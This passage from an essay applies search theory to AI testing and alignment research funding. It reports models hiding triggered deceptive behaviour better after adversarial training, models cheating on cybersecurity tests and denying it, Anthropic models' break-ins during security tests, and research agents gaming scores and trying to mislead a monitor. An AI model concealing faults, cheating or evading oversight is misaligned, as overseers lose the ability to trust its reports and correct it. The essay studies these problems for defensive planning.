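for distances up to $4q$, so the most valuable distance is $3q$. The researcher also chooses how hard to search. To have a chance $\rho$ of finding the answer, the researcher pays a cost of $\eta\,(\operatorname{erf}^{-1}\rho)^2\,d$, where $\eta$ measures how expensive research is and $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function from the normal distribution. The cost rises in proportion to the distance because the first guess is less accurate further out.

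Near $3q$, a slightly easier question is worth almost as much and costs noticeably less, so the researcher always chooses a distance below $3q$. With $\eta=1$, the researcher does best with a distance of $2.1q$ and a 36% chance of success. A society that gets the benefits but doesn't bear all the costs would prefer a more distant question and a more thorough search. If it bore all the costs and cared only about the present, it would agree with the researcher.

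But the researcher gets no reward for making later research easier. With $\eta=1$, if somebody answers a question at $6q$, the next person chooses a question halfway between that one and existing knowledge, and succeeds 54% of the time instead of 36%.

*A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) shows that in a two-period version without research costs, a planner would never make such a long jump and then fill the gap. In Gans's added model of citations, researchers spend too much time filling gaps if they get a lot of credit for work that overlaps with other people's. Giving more credit for unique contributions brings their choices closer to what society needs, much as in Collet and Korman's model.

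### Different people, different lamps

The ten friends did badly because they all had the same lamp. In *Look Under the Light Post*, Worley advises people to each search under their own lamp, which assumes that their lamps differ.

Suppose there are ten equally likely places and ten people with an hour each. Each person has a detection rate of 1 per hour in one place, a different one for each person, and 0.1 everywhere else. If they all search where their own rate is highest, they find the target 63% of the time. If they all search the same place, they find it 9% of the time. If all ten have their high rate in the same place, even the best plan succeeds only 16% of the time. Worley's advice is therefore very good when people's skills differ, but much weaker for a field that recruits people with similar training, who may each believe they are using a special skill.

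The lamps also have to be in places where the target might be. Suppose there is an eleventh place where everyone's detection rate is 0.1, and the other ten remain equally likely to contain the target. If the target has more than about a 40% chance of being in the eleventh place, at least one person should leave their own lamp to search there. At 50%, five of them should. At 80%, all ten should, and they will find the target 51% of the time, compared with 13% if they all stay at their own lamps.

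Finally, people have to report what they find, as Worley says. They should probably report failures too, so that others with the same skills don't repeat the search. Reporting failures seems fairly safe, since players in the mountain experiment who saw a topaz explored about as much as those who saw nothing, while those who saw a fairly good find narrowed their search.

### Why people stay on easy problems

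A field can also drift towards easy problems because of who stays in it. In the 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth, an alignment researcher who believes this has happened to AI alignment, imagines two newcomers who each get a few months of funding. One studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. The other studies debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

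To see how strong this effect could be, suppose equal numbers of people start on easy and hard problems each year. Suppose also that 90% of those on easy problems produce enough to continue for another year, compared with 60% of those on hard ones. People then stay on easy problems for an average of ten years and on hard ones for two and a half, so in the long run 80% of the field works on easy problems. This would happen whether or not the easy problems mattered. Wentworth accepts that they might be the right ones to work on.

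Wentworth suspects that companies make a similar selection. If an AI company's chief executive hears from two safety experts and only one has views that could justify continuing to race, the company will probably adopt that expert's views. Wentworth also thinks many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to start, and justify it later.

The essay supports all this with imagined people rather than data, but researchers could test the selection model. A training programme could ask outside experts to rate the importance of each newcomer's problem at the start. It could then record what each person produced in the first six months, and whether they were still working on the problem two years later. If Wentworth is right, people with more output will be more likely to stay, and among people with similar output, the importance of the problem will make little difference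 to whether they stay.

That result would show that selection happens, but not that it does harm. Someone who leaves a hard problem may be right that they have almost no chance of solving it, and in that case they should leave, according to the search index. To test whether selection does harm, a funder could hold a lottery among people working on hard problems and give the winners five years of funding regardless of what they produce. If the winners stay and the losers leave, the need for visible results was probably driving people away. If some of the winners then solve their problems, the field has been losing valuable work.

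A lack of solutions would be harder to interpret. If twenty winners each had an independent 5% chance of success, which might be worth funding, all twenty would still fail about 36% of the time.

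## When the target avoids the light

In the searches so far, how well the man could see in a place had nothing to do with whether he dropped his keys there. Now suppose a friend has taken the keys to stop him driving home drunk. She knows the lamp and the park as well as he does, and she will hide the keys where he will take longest to find them.

Mathematicians call this a *search game*. Lidbetter traces the version with separate places to a 1963 paper by Bram. The hider chooses a place, the searcher chooses an order in which to look, and neither knows the other's choice. As before, a look in place $i$ takes time $t_i$ and, if the target is there, finds it with probability $q_i$. The searcher tries to minimize the average time to find the target, and the hider tries to maximize it.

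### The equalising strategy

The friend could always hide the keys in the park, the obvious choice because each look there finds them only one time in ten. The man can work this out and search only the park, and he will need ten looks on average. If she sometimes leaves them under the lamp, he will have to look there too.

By Blackwell's rule, the man starts with the place that has the highest search index, $p_iq_i/t_i$. The friend can deny him a good place to start by choosing her probabilities so that the index is the same everywhere. If the common value is $c$, then $p_i = c\,t_i/q_i$, and since the probabilities must add up to one,

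$$p_i=\frac{t_i/q_i}{\sum_j t_j/q_j}$$

This is the hider's *equalising strategy*. The ratio $t_i/q_i$ is the average time the man would need to find the keys in place $i$ if he knew they were there. The friend hides the keys in each place with probability proportional to that time.

With equal search times and detection chances of 0.9 and 0.1, finding the keys takes an average of 1.1 looks if they are under the lamp and 10 if they are in the park. She therefore hides them in the park 90% of the time. The index is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under the lamp and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the park, so the man no longer has a reason to start in the light.

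The table gives the average number of looks he needs if he knows her probabilities and replies as well as he can.

| Chance that she uses the park | Average looks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 |
| 90% | 10.4 |
| 94.5% | 10.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 |

She gains a lot by favouring the park and only a little by sometimes using the lamp. The equalising strategy also favours the park slightly less than her best strategy does.

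### When the hider should go darker still

Lidbetter shows why with a different pair of places, which take the same time to search. If the target is there, a look finds it with probability 1/2 in the dim place and 15/16 in the bright one. The equalising strategy puts the target in the dim place with probability 15/23, or about 65%.

One failed look in the bright place reduces its index by the same factor as four failed looks reduce the dim place's index, because $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. The searcher's best reply is therefore to repeat a cycle of one bright look and four dim ones, starting with either place.

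| Cycle | Average looks if the target is in the dim place | If it is in the bright place |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then four dim | 3.07 | 1.33 |
| Dim, bright, then three dim | 2.53 | 2.33 |

The hider takes longer to find in the dim place under both search cycles, so she should hide there more often, with a probability of 15/19, or 79%. The searcher should always start in the dim place, looking there once with probability 16/19 or twice with probability 3/19 before trying the bright place. He then needs 2.49 looks on average, compared with 2.46 against the equalising strategy, so the hider makes the search about 1% longer.

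The equalising strategy makes the searcher indifferent only about his first look. A bright place is also worse for the hider because one failed look there almost rules it out, so the searcher knows to concentrate elsewhere. Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, call this the place's future benefit and measure it by $-\ln(1-q)/t$. They randomly generated 5,000 two-place games. The hider's best strategy differed from the equalising one in 3,049 of them, and in all but 48 of those it made more use of the place with the lower future benefit.

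If the hider can move after every failed look, the searcher learns nothing useful from failing, and the equalising strategy is exactly optimal for the hider. It is also optimal for a hider who can't move if every place has the same detection chance, even when the search times differ. In other games it is usually close to optimal. When Clarkson and Lin drew detection chances between 0.1 and 0.9, it was exactly optimal in 43% of games with two places and only 7% with five, but in 95% of games it came within 1.8% of the longest search the hider could force.

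### Why the searcher can't ignore the lamp

If the man searched only the park, a friend who guessed this would leave the keys under the lamp, and he would never find them. If she never hid them under the lamp, he would never look there, so she would do better to hide them there. When both play as well as possible, she hides the keys in each place some of the time, he searches every place, and his average time to find them is the same wherever they are.

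In this example, he should look seven times in the park, once under the lamp, and then another 21 or 22 times in the park before he tries the lamp again. This takes 10.5 looks on average, only slightly more than the ten he would need if he knew the keys were in the park.

The searcher may also have to be unpredictable. Suppose there are ten boxes, and looking in the right one always finds the target. If the hider can predict the order in which he opens them, she will choose the last box and he will need ten looks. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to open them from first to last or in reverse, he will need 5.5 looks on average, wherever the target is.

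Randomising matters most when each look is likely to succeed. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) prove in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* that a searcher who faces equally good places can sometimes do as well with a fixed order as with a random one, even if the hider knows the order. With two places and a detection chance of one half in each, the searcher can look in A, then twice in B, and then alternate between A and B. He finds the target in 3.5 looks on average wherever it is, because the extra early look in B makes up for starting in A. If the detection chance is above one half, the first look matters too much, and no fixed order is as good as a random one.

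Bui and colleagues point out that a military commander may find it hard to justify staking lives on the roll of a die, so a good fixed plan is useful. For the lamp and the park, the best plan uses chance only to choose between 21 and 22 looks. A searcher who always chose 21 would lose less than 0.1%.

### How faults end up in the dark

Most of an AI model's faults can be hard to find because the model hides them, because developers have removed the obvious ones, or because testers have already searched the places that are easiest to search. These causes are easy to confuse because testers see few faults in each case, but the best response depends on the cause.

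Search games describe deliberate hiding. A model that is bad at arithmetic can't hide this on purpose. To hide something, a model must have an aim its developers didn't intend, know roughly what testers can see, and use that knowledge to avoid detection. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which a model needs to do in order to hide, but this doesn't show that they have anything to hide. Testers who suspect deliberate hiding should vary their tests in ways the model can't predict. They should also keep checking for obvious faults, for the same reason that the man should keep checking under the lamp.

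**Selection** needs no hider. Suppose each new version of a model adds ten faults that a round of testing catches nine times in ten, and ten that it catches one time in ten. The developers fix every fault they find and leave the rest. Faults of each kind build up until a round of testing removes as many as a new version adds. If $S$ is the number present before a round, this happens when $qS = 10$, or

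$$S=\frac{10}{q}$$

That is about 11 faults of the easy kind and 100 of the hard kind. So 90% of the faults are in the dark, the same share that the equalising strategy would put there. The developers might not notice, because each round finds ten faults of each kind, which makes the two kinds look equally common.

This kind of selection probably affects every model whose developers test it and correct what they find. Correction can make matters worse if it only hides a fault. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. One method, adversarial training, taught the models to conceal the behaviour better while keeping it. The researchers had planted this fault, so the experiment shows that training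 can have this effect, but not how often it does with faults that arise on their own. Developers can partly protect themselves by reserving a few tests for measurement and never training a model to pass them.

A long earlier search changes where the searchers should believe the target is, but it doesn't move the target. If a single fault is equally likely to be in the lit place or the dark one, one failed look in each leaves a 90% chance that it is in the dark. The ordinary rule for dividing effort already allows for this, provided that the searchers count other people's failed looks as well as their own. This reasoning applies to a model that people have tested for months, but less to a new model, because training may have introduced faults that the old one didn't have.

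An earlier search is also the most likely of these reasons why a solution to the alignment problem would be in the dark. Useful ideas don't avoid researchers, and nobody removes them for being visible, but people may already have tried the easy ones.

The amount of light can change too. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, described it as a rare opportunity for safety that some AI systems reason in human language, because people can check that reasoning for bad intentions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that let people catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected. This makes faults harder to find, whatever their cause, but it doesn't show that models are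 hiding them deliberately. In the selection example, if tests caught one hard fault in twenty instead of one in ten, the number of hard faults would eventually double to 200.

### Faults that ordinary testing finds

Many faults are easy to see. The same institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The denials might have misled testers who relied on asking the models, but the tests caught the cheating.

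Anthropic found its models' four break-ins by reviewing its own records of security tests. It missed one at first because it had left the relevant transcripts out of its scan, even though they were easy to search.

These cases show that ordinary testing is worth doing, but they can't show what share of faults it finds. We know only about the faults that somebody found, so known faults would look easy to find even if most faults were hard to find.

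Testers therefore often have to plan without knowing whether anything is hiding from them. The man has the same problem if he can't remember whether he dropped his keys or his friend hid them. Suppose that, if he dropped them, they are equally likely to be under the lamp or in the park. The best plan for dropped keys then takes 6.7 looks on average, while the plan designed to beat his friend takes 10.5. If she did hide them and expects him to use the plan for dropped keys, she will choose the park, and he will need about 12 looks instead of 10.5. In this example, wrongly suspecting her adds 3.8 looks, which is more than the roughly 1.5 added by wrongly trusting her.

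When testing an AI model, missing a dangerous fault may be much worse than searching slowly, which is a reason to lean towards assuming that the model is hiding faults. The choice of plan matters less after many rounds of testing and repair. Once 90% of the remaining faults are in the dark, the best plan for faults that aren't hiding takes 10.4 looks on average to find one, and the plan for a clever hider takes 10.5. By then, testers should spend most of their effort in the dark whether or not the model is hiding anything.

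## Dividing an alignment research portfolio

Funders and research leaders face the man's choice of where to search, but on a larger scale. They have to decide on a *research portfolio*, the division of a field's people and money among research areas. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field's portfolio is a good one.

Wentworth thinks the field's current portfolio is very bad. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth wrote that the large majority of people in AI safety work on what is easy rather than on plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. Wentworth mostly assumes this, since arguing it project by project would fill hundreds of pages, and refers doubters to older essays such as Soares's on the hard bits of alignment. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form their own community,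 because Wentworth says such people tend to see a way to approach the hard problems immediately.

A prominent reply was that much of this so-called streetlighting is a reasonable preference for problems people can make progress on, and becomes a mistake only when they stop asking whether the problem matters. Because theorists publish different lists of the core difficulties, many of them must be wrong, and a researcher who refuses to leave a hard problem may be stuck on an irrelevant one. The example given was decision theory, which by the reply's guess had once taken up about 30% of researchers' time.

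Two later reviews of the essay divide in much the same way. One reviewer judged it unhelpful on balance, repeated the point about tractability, and said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people entering the field. The other found the essay insightful but doubted that alignment research should aim to solve one given problem rather than to gain a deep scientific understanding of AI.

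In search theory terms, Wentworth mostly argues that the prior probability in the light is low, while the critics mostly argue that the detection rate in the dark is low. Both could be right, in which case what the field should do depends on how low the probability and the detection rate are.

### An invented portfolio

Suppose the field needs one result, which is in one of three areas. The first covers faults of present models, such as deceiving users or obeying malicious instructions. The second covers methods meant to remain effective when AI systems do work that people can't follow, and the third is foundational theory. The numbers below are made up, and the unit of effort is 100 researcher-years.

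| Area | Chance that the result is there | Detection rate | Search index at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults of present models | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Methods beyond human ability | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Foundational theory | 20% | 0.03 | 0.006 |

If the result is in the first area, 100 researcher-years have a 63% chance of finding it. The same effort has a chance of about 10% in the second area and 3% in the third.

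By Koopman's rule, everyone should start on present models and stay until that index has fallen to 0.05, which takes $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ units, or 179 researcher-years. After that, the second area gets ten-elevenths of any further effort. Theory joins only when both of the other indexes have fallen to 0.006:

$$\ln\frac{0.3}{0.006}+\frac{1}{0.1}\ln\frac{0.05}{0.006}\approx 3.9+21.2=25.1$$

That is about 2,500 researcher-years.

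| Total researcher-years | Present models | Beyond human ability | Theory | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| 500 | 208 | 292 | 0 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 345 | 1,655 | 0 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 560 | 3,810 | 5,630 | 95% |

These totals include everything the field has already done. Suppose the field puts 80% of its effort into present models and 20% into the second area, in line with the earlier selection model, where 80% of people ended up on easy problems. With 500 researcher-years, it succeeds 34% of the time, which is not much worse than the best plan. With 2,000, it succeeds only 46% of the time, compared with 69% under the best plan. The kind of drift toward easy problems that Wentworth criticizes can therefore be nearly harmless for a young field and serious for a large one, even if the split of effort never changes.

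The example also treats the areas as alternatives. If the field needs a separate result from each area, and each does contain one, the best division of 2,000 researcher-years is about 252, 763 and 985, and theory's share rises from nothing to almost half. So the funder needs to know whether the areas are alternatives or all necessary before arguing about whether the chance for theory is 20% or 15%.

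### Value the field would get anyway

Companies that sell AI models have their own reasons to fix faults that annoy customers or embarrass the company. If a company would have fixed a fault anyway, a charity that pays for the same work at most gets it fixed sooner.

If the world would get some share of the value in the first area without the funder's help, the funder should multiply that area's index by the remaining share.

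| Share the world would get anyway | Present models | Beyond human ability | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 292 | 0 |
| Half | 145 | 355 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 438 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 500 | 0 |

At nine-tenths, all 500 researcher-years go to the second area, but with a slightly larger budget, some would go back to present models.

The funder can use Koopman's formula to estimate this share from how much other people will work on the problem. If the result is in the first area, the others would need about 230 researcher-years of work there for a 90% chance of finding it, compared with 2,300 if it is in the second. This assumes that they are as good as the funder's own people, finish in time and share what they find, though a company might keep its results private.

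Doubts about whether the answer is in the first area have the same effect on the division. Only the product of chance, value and rate matters, so cutting the 30% chance to 3% without changing the second area's numbers would also send everyone to the second area. Two funders could therefore agree on the whole portfolio even if one thinks work on present models is useless and the other thinks it is so useful that companies are bound to do it.

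Wentworth made a strong version of this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued that if this works for alignment, humanity probably survives anyway, so people who want to lower the risk of extinction should mostly prepare for the case in which it fails.

Iterative design could fail because a system's abilities jump suddenly or because the system deceives its testers, but Wentworth was more interested in ordinary failures. For example, an executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, and they make the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human ratings has much the same effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. Iterative design may also fail because people don't know what to look for. Someone asks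 an AI system for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works, but never thinks to ask whether it could also be used to make a bomb. Similarly, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, which was easy to see, but its harm took decades to show.

These are good reasons to expect some failures that trial and error won't catch. But it doesn't follow that most effort should go to them, because even where humanity probably survives, more research could raise its chances. Suppose there is an even chance that trial and error works. If it works, humanity's chance of survival is 90%, and one more research programme would raise it to 94%. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%, and a programme of the same size would raise it to 11%. The first programme adds two percentage points overall and the second adds half a point. If the two improvements were swapped, the second programme would be better. The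 funder has to compare what more work would change in each case, which depends on the detection rate as well as the danger.

There are also cases between these two. Feedback can be slow or misleading without being absent, and researchers can sometimes restate a problem to make parts of it testable. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response, discusses whether careful iteration could turn one kind of AI system into one that always accepts correction. The initial system is fairly powerful, more or less under control, and accepts correction in situations like those it trained on. The writer thinks that building a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

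### A larger prize in theory

With the original numbers, if a result in foundational theory were worth ten times as much as a result elsewhere, perhaps because it would apply to every later system, theory's index would be $10\times0.2\times0.03=0.06$. This is above the second area's 0.05, so theory would receive effort before the second area. Of 500 researcher-years, 171 would go to present models, 329 to theory and none to the second area.

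The chance of finding anything falls from 39% to 26%, but the expected value rises by about 11%. Nearly half of the new total comes from a 2% chance that the theory research succeeds. The funder should expect most of the money to produce no results, and should tell donors this before they ask.

The result is sensitive to how much a find in theory is worth. If it is worth six times as much, theory still gets nothing from a budget of 500. People who work on theory may be right that it is worth ten times as much, but nobody has measured this, and the difference between six and ten changes where several hundred people in the example would work.

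### Where the numbers could come from

Experts are the obvious source. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 rated at least one area. For each area they rated, respondents scored their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and the second was that spending $10 million on it over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

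They called the average answers importance and tractability and multiplied them to get a promise score. The table shows a few of the 76 areas with enough ratings.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11.0 |
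| Optimization and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.7 |

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Embedded agency is the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and is the closest of these areas to the foundational theory in the example. Optimization and loss landscapes, the lowest-rated area, is ordinary machine-learning theory about how training works. O'Brien and colleagues report that theoretical work clustered at the bottom. That is true of ordinary machine-learning theory, but embedded agency ranked higher, at 59th out of 76.

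It would be a mistake to put these scores straight into Koopman's rule, even though multiplying importance by tractability resembles multiplying probability by detection rate. A scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement cannot record that one area is a hundred times harder than another. The best area scores less than five times as much as the worst, while the indexes in the invented example differ by a factor of fifty.

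The second statement also favours well-lit areas, because progress there is easier to measure, which can raise their scores. An area that needs five years of groundwork will score badly on what $10 million can do in two. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this and listed separately the areas that scored high on importance and much lower on tractability. These poorly lit areas include theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge, but most of the others are practical security problems, such as controlling access to models (4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability) and keeping a model from copying itself out of the company (4.00 and 2.75).

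It might be better to ask how many researcher-years would give an even chance of finding the result, if the area contains it, because people would then be guessing the right quantity, even if they guessed badly. The answer is $\ln 2/w$ in the units of the example, or about 69 researcher-years for present models, 690 for the second area and 2,300 for theory.

The survey had no question about how much of the value the world would get anyway. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another survey, comes closer to measuring this. Its experts rated 24 risks twice, first assuming that organizations and governments do nothing new and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures. The second rating estimates the risk that would remain after others act. Even with those measures, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. A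 funder would still have to work out which research would reduce these risks.

Finally, the funder has to know where effort goes now, because an area's index depends on how much work people have already done there. The closest thing to a census is a yearly list of projects and papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes people moving from technical work into governance, and a shift the year before from alignment to control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. It also notes that researchers outside the usual forums are hard to find. The 2025 edition has around 800 links, up from about 300, partly because of a more thorough search. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a member of one listed group reported that the titles given for its work seemed to have been made up by a language model. The number of links is also a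 poor measure of researcher-years, because a well-lit area produces more papers for the same effort.

### How far the experts disagree

O'Brien and colleagues' averages come from very few raters. Three people gave the top area its perfect score for importance, and most of the leading areas had three to nine raters, so the order of the first five could easily be due to chance.

For some areas, the raters also disagreed in ways the average doesn't show. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance would be about 4 if half the raters gave the lowest score and half the highest. It was 2.95 for the importance of feature and circuit analysis, the part of interpretability that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms, and 2.97, with twelve raters, for the tractability of building AI systems that people can formally verify. The raters agreed much more about monitoring agents and detecting hidden abilities,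 which are in the better-lit part of the field. This isn't surprising, since people have less reason to disagree about a method they have seen work.

The raters had also chosen the subjects they felt qualified to judge, so many were probably scoring their own line of work. All but one rated at least one area as both important and tractable.

Researchers disagree about individual projects too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers score research proposals written by an AI model. They estimated from the scores that two researchers would agree on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and scored again, agreement rose to 68% among judgments they held with strong confidence.

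Some of the disagreement was about whether a technique would work, but some arose because one person had misread the proposal. Misreadings are easy to correct, but a funder who just averages ratings collected by post won't correct them. The low figures may exaggerate the problem, though, because many of the proposals answered the same question and came from the same model. Choosing between whole areas may be easier than choosing between such similar proposals.

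Estimates of the total risk have also shifted. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency used to put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50%, and now puts it at 5–8% even if alignment makes no further progress. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left a safety job after seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The article disputes both views and argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

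These two changes of mind affect a portfolio differently. If every area becomes a sixth as valuable, the best division stays the same, and the only question is whether to spend the money on something else altogether. Garriga-Alonso's view is about the dark areas in particular, and accepting it would mean moving everyone who stayed to the lit areas.

A funder who can't tell which expert is right can average their estimates before applying the rule, as Stone's team did with its three accounts of the crash. Suppose half the experts think a result in theory is worth ten times as much as a result in either of the other two areas, and half think it is worth the same. On average, they value it at 5.5 times as much. With 500 researcher-years, theory still gets nothing, but with 2,000 it gets about 1,025, more than the other two areas together. Splitting the money between the two camps would be worse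 by the funder's own estimates.

### How much time is left

A field of 500 people does 500 researcher-years of work in one year, 2,000 in four and 10,000 in twenty. In the example, someone who expects the decisive AI systems in four months should put everyone on present models. Someone who expects them in four years should put most people on the second area, and someone who expects them in twenty should put more than half of the total researcher-years into theory.

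People often use this as an argument for staying in the light when time is short. It works only for a field that is just starting. Suppose the field has already spent 400 researcher-years on present models and 100 on the second area. The first index has fallen to 0.0055 and the second is still 0.045, so the next person should work on the second area even if there are only a few months left. A short deadline is a reason to choose the place with the highest index, and after years under the lamp, that may be the park. (New models do bring new faults, which partly restores the first index. A company about to release a model has good reason to look for them.)

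Some critics of the field use deadlines to argue the opposite. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one thought interpretability research would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Another thought the field as it was in 2024 would eventually solve alignment by moving from one streetlight to the next, but that this would take far too long.

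These critics see tractable work as preparation that is worthless if left half finished. If they are right, a short deadline is a reason to skip it. But their argument also requires that someone have a real chance of solving the less tractable problems without it. Wentworth's evidence for this is personal experience with physicists and the attendees of one theory conference, which is some evidence that such people see ways to start on these problems but much weaker evidence that they would solve them.

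### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of this work, and they are best at the part with clear scores. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight open-ended research tasks. The model or expert chose experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts using less than half as much computing for experiments, and its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the human average.

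On this measure of efficiency, the leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, and that pace hasn't changed recently, so it would be rash to extend the faster trend very far. The test also starts from a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure the choice of problem, which Sherburn counts as part of research taste and which is the main decision in building a portfolio.

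In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten faults in current models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. Teams of five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each on a small model for about half an hour and kept those that scored well. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

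For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The test favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. It may be more telling that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

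Now suppose that AI labour speeds up research tenfold in some of the three areas, and that the field has 500 researcher-years of human time.

| Where AI speeds up the work | Present models | Beyond human ability | Theory | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 208 | 292 | 0 | 39% |
| Present models only | 45 | 455 | 0 | 48% |
| The first two areas | 62 | 438 | 0 | 79% |
| Everywhere | 45 | 268 | 187 | 85% |

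In every case, people should spend less time on present models, because AI labour makes that area easier to search, and a very easy area takes little time. In the example, most of the people working there should move to the second area, even though a funder impressed by how well agents fix measurable faults might want to hire more people to work with them.

Some researchers would have to stay behind to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to improve if no benchmark exists for a fault, and that some faults may appear only in long tasks that take days to run. They also found that improving the score on a single benchmark didn't produce a method that worked elsewhere. Turning a vague danger into several good tests lets machines take over the work on it. That may now be the most valuable work on present models, provided the tests capture the original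 danger.

There is less evidence that AI systems can do the darker work. Researchers agree with each other about 77% of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals in the final version of Baig and colleagues' test, *TASTE*. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, and most models did hardly better than chance. One of the test's developers said online that it was unclear whether training a model to do well on one such test would improve its performance on others. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to propose research based on the literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published the next year. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

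Both tests measure how closely a model agrees with human researchers. If Wentworth is right that most of those researchers are searching under the streetlight, a model with better judgment than theirs would score badly.

### Leaving the dark to later systems

Many researchers hope to make present models trustworthy and then have them or their successors solve the harder problems, as in Leike's plan. Wentworth lists this among the justifications people give for avoiding hard problems. Some people may use it that way, but it could also be correct.

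To test it, suppose a field has 100 people and five years, leaving out theory. The field could spend the first four years either on present models or on methods meant to work beyond human ability. AI labour may make research ten times as fast in the fifth year. Whether or not it does, the field uses that year as well as it can under both plans.

| What happens | Present models first | Harder methods first |
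|---|---|---|
| AI labour doesn't help | 34% | 35% |
| It helps with present models only | 34% | 48% |
| It helps with both | 61% | 62% |
| The work has to stop after year four | 29% | 16% |

In the first three rows, leaving the hard problem until last gains nothing. AI labour helps with easy problems at least as much as with hard ones, so people could just as well leave the easy ones until last. If it helps only with work that is easy to check, as is mostly the case now, people should leave the easy problems until last.

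The last row gives the strongest case in this table for starting in the light. Powerful systems might arrive early, and it would then help to have finished the quick work. In this example, if AI helps only with work on present models, starting in the light is better when the chance of an early stop is above about 51%. If AI helps with both, a chance of about 6% is enough.

A stronger reason, not shown in the table, is that AI labour is useful only if people can trust it. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. A few tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating, but the tasks had objective scores and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Where people have to judge the answer themselves, they could accept a false solution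 and stop searching.

Suppose AI labour will help with both areas in the fifth year, but only if four years of work on present models have made it trustworthy. The two plans then no longer have the same fifth year. Starting with present models succeeds 61% of the time, and starting with harder methods succeeds 35% of the time. People who defend starting with present models therefore need to show that fixing present faults makes later systems trustworthy on work nobody can check, which is itself a question from the second area. In an early experiment of roughly this kind, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an unfinished version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in behavioural audits to 65%, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the audits were automated, and people can still check both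 models.
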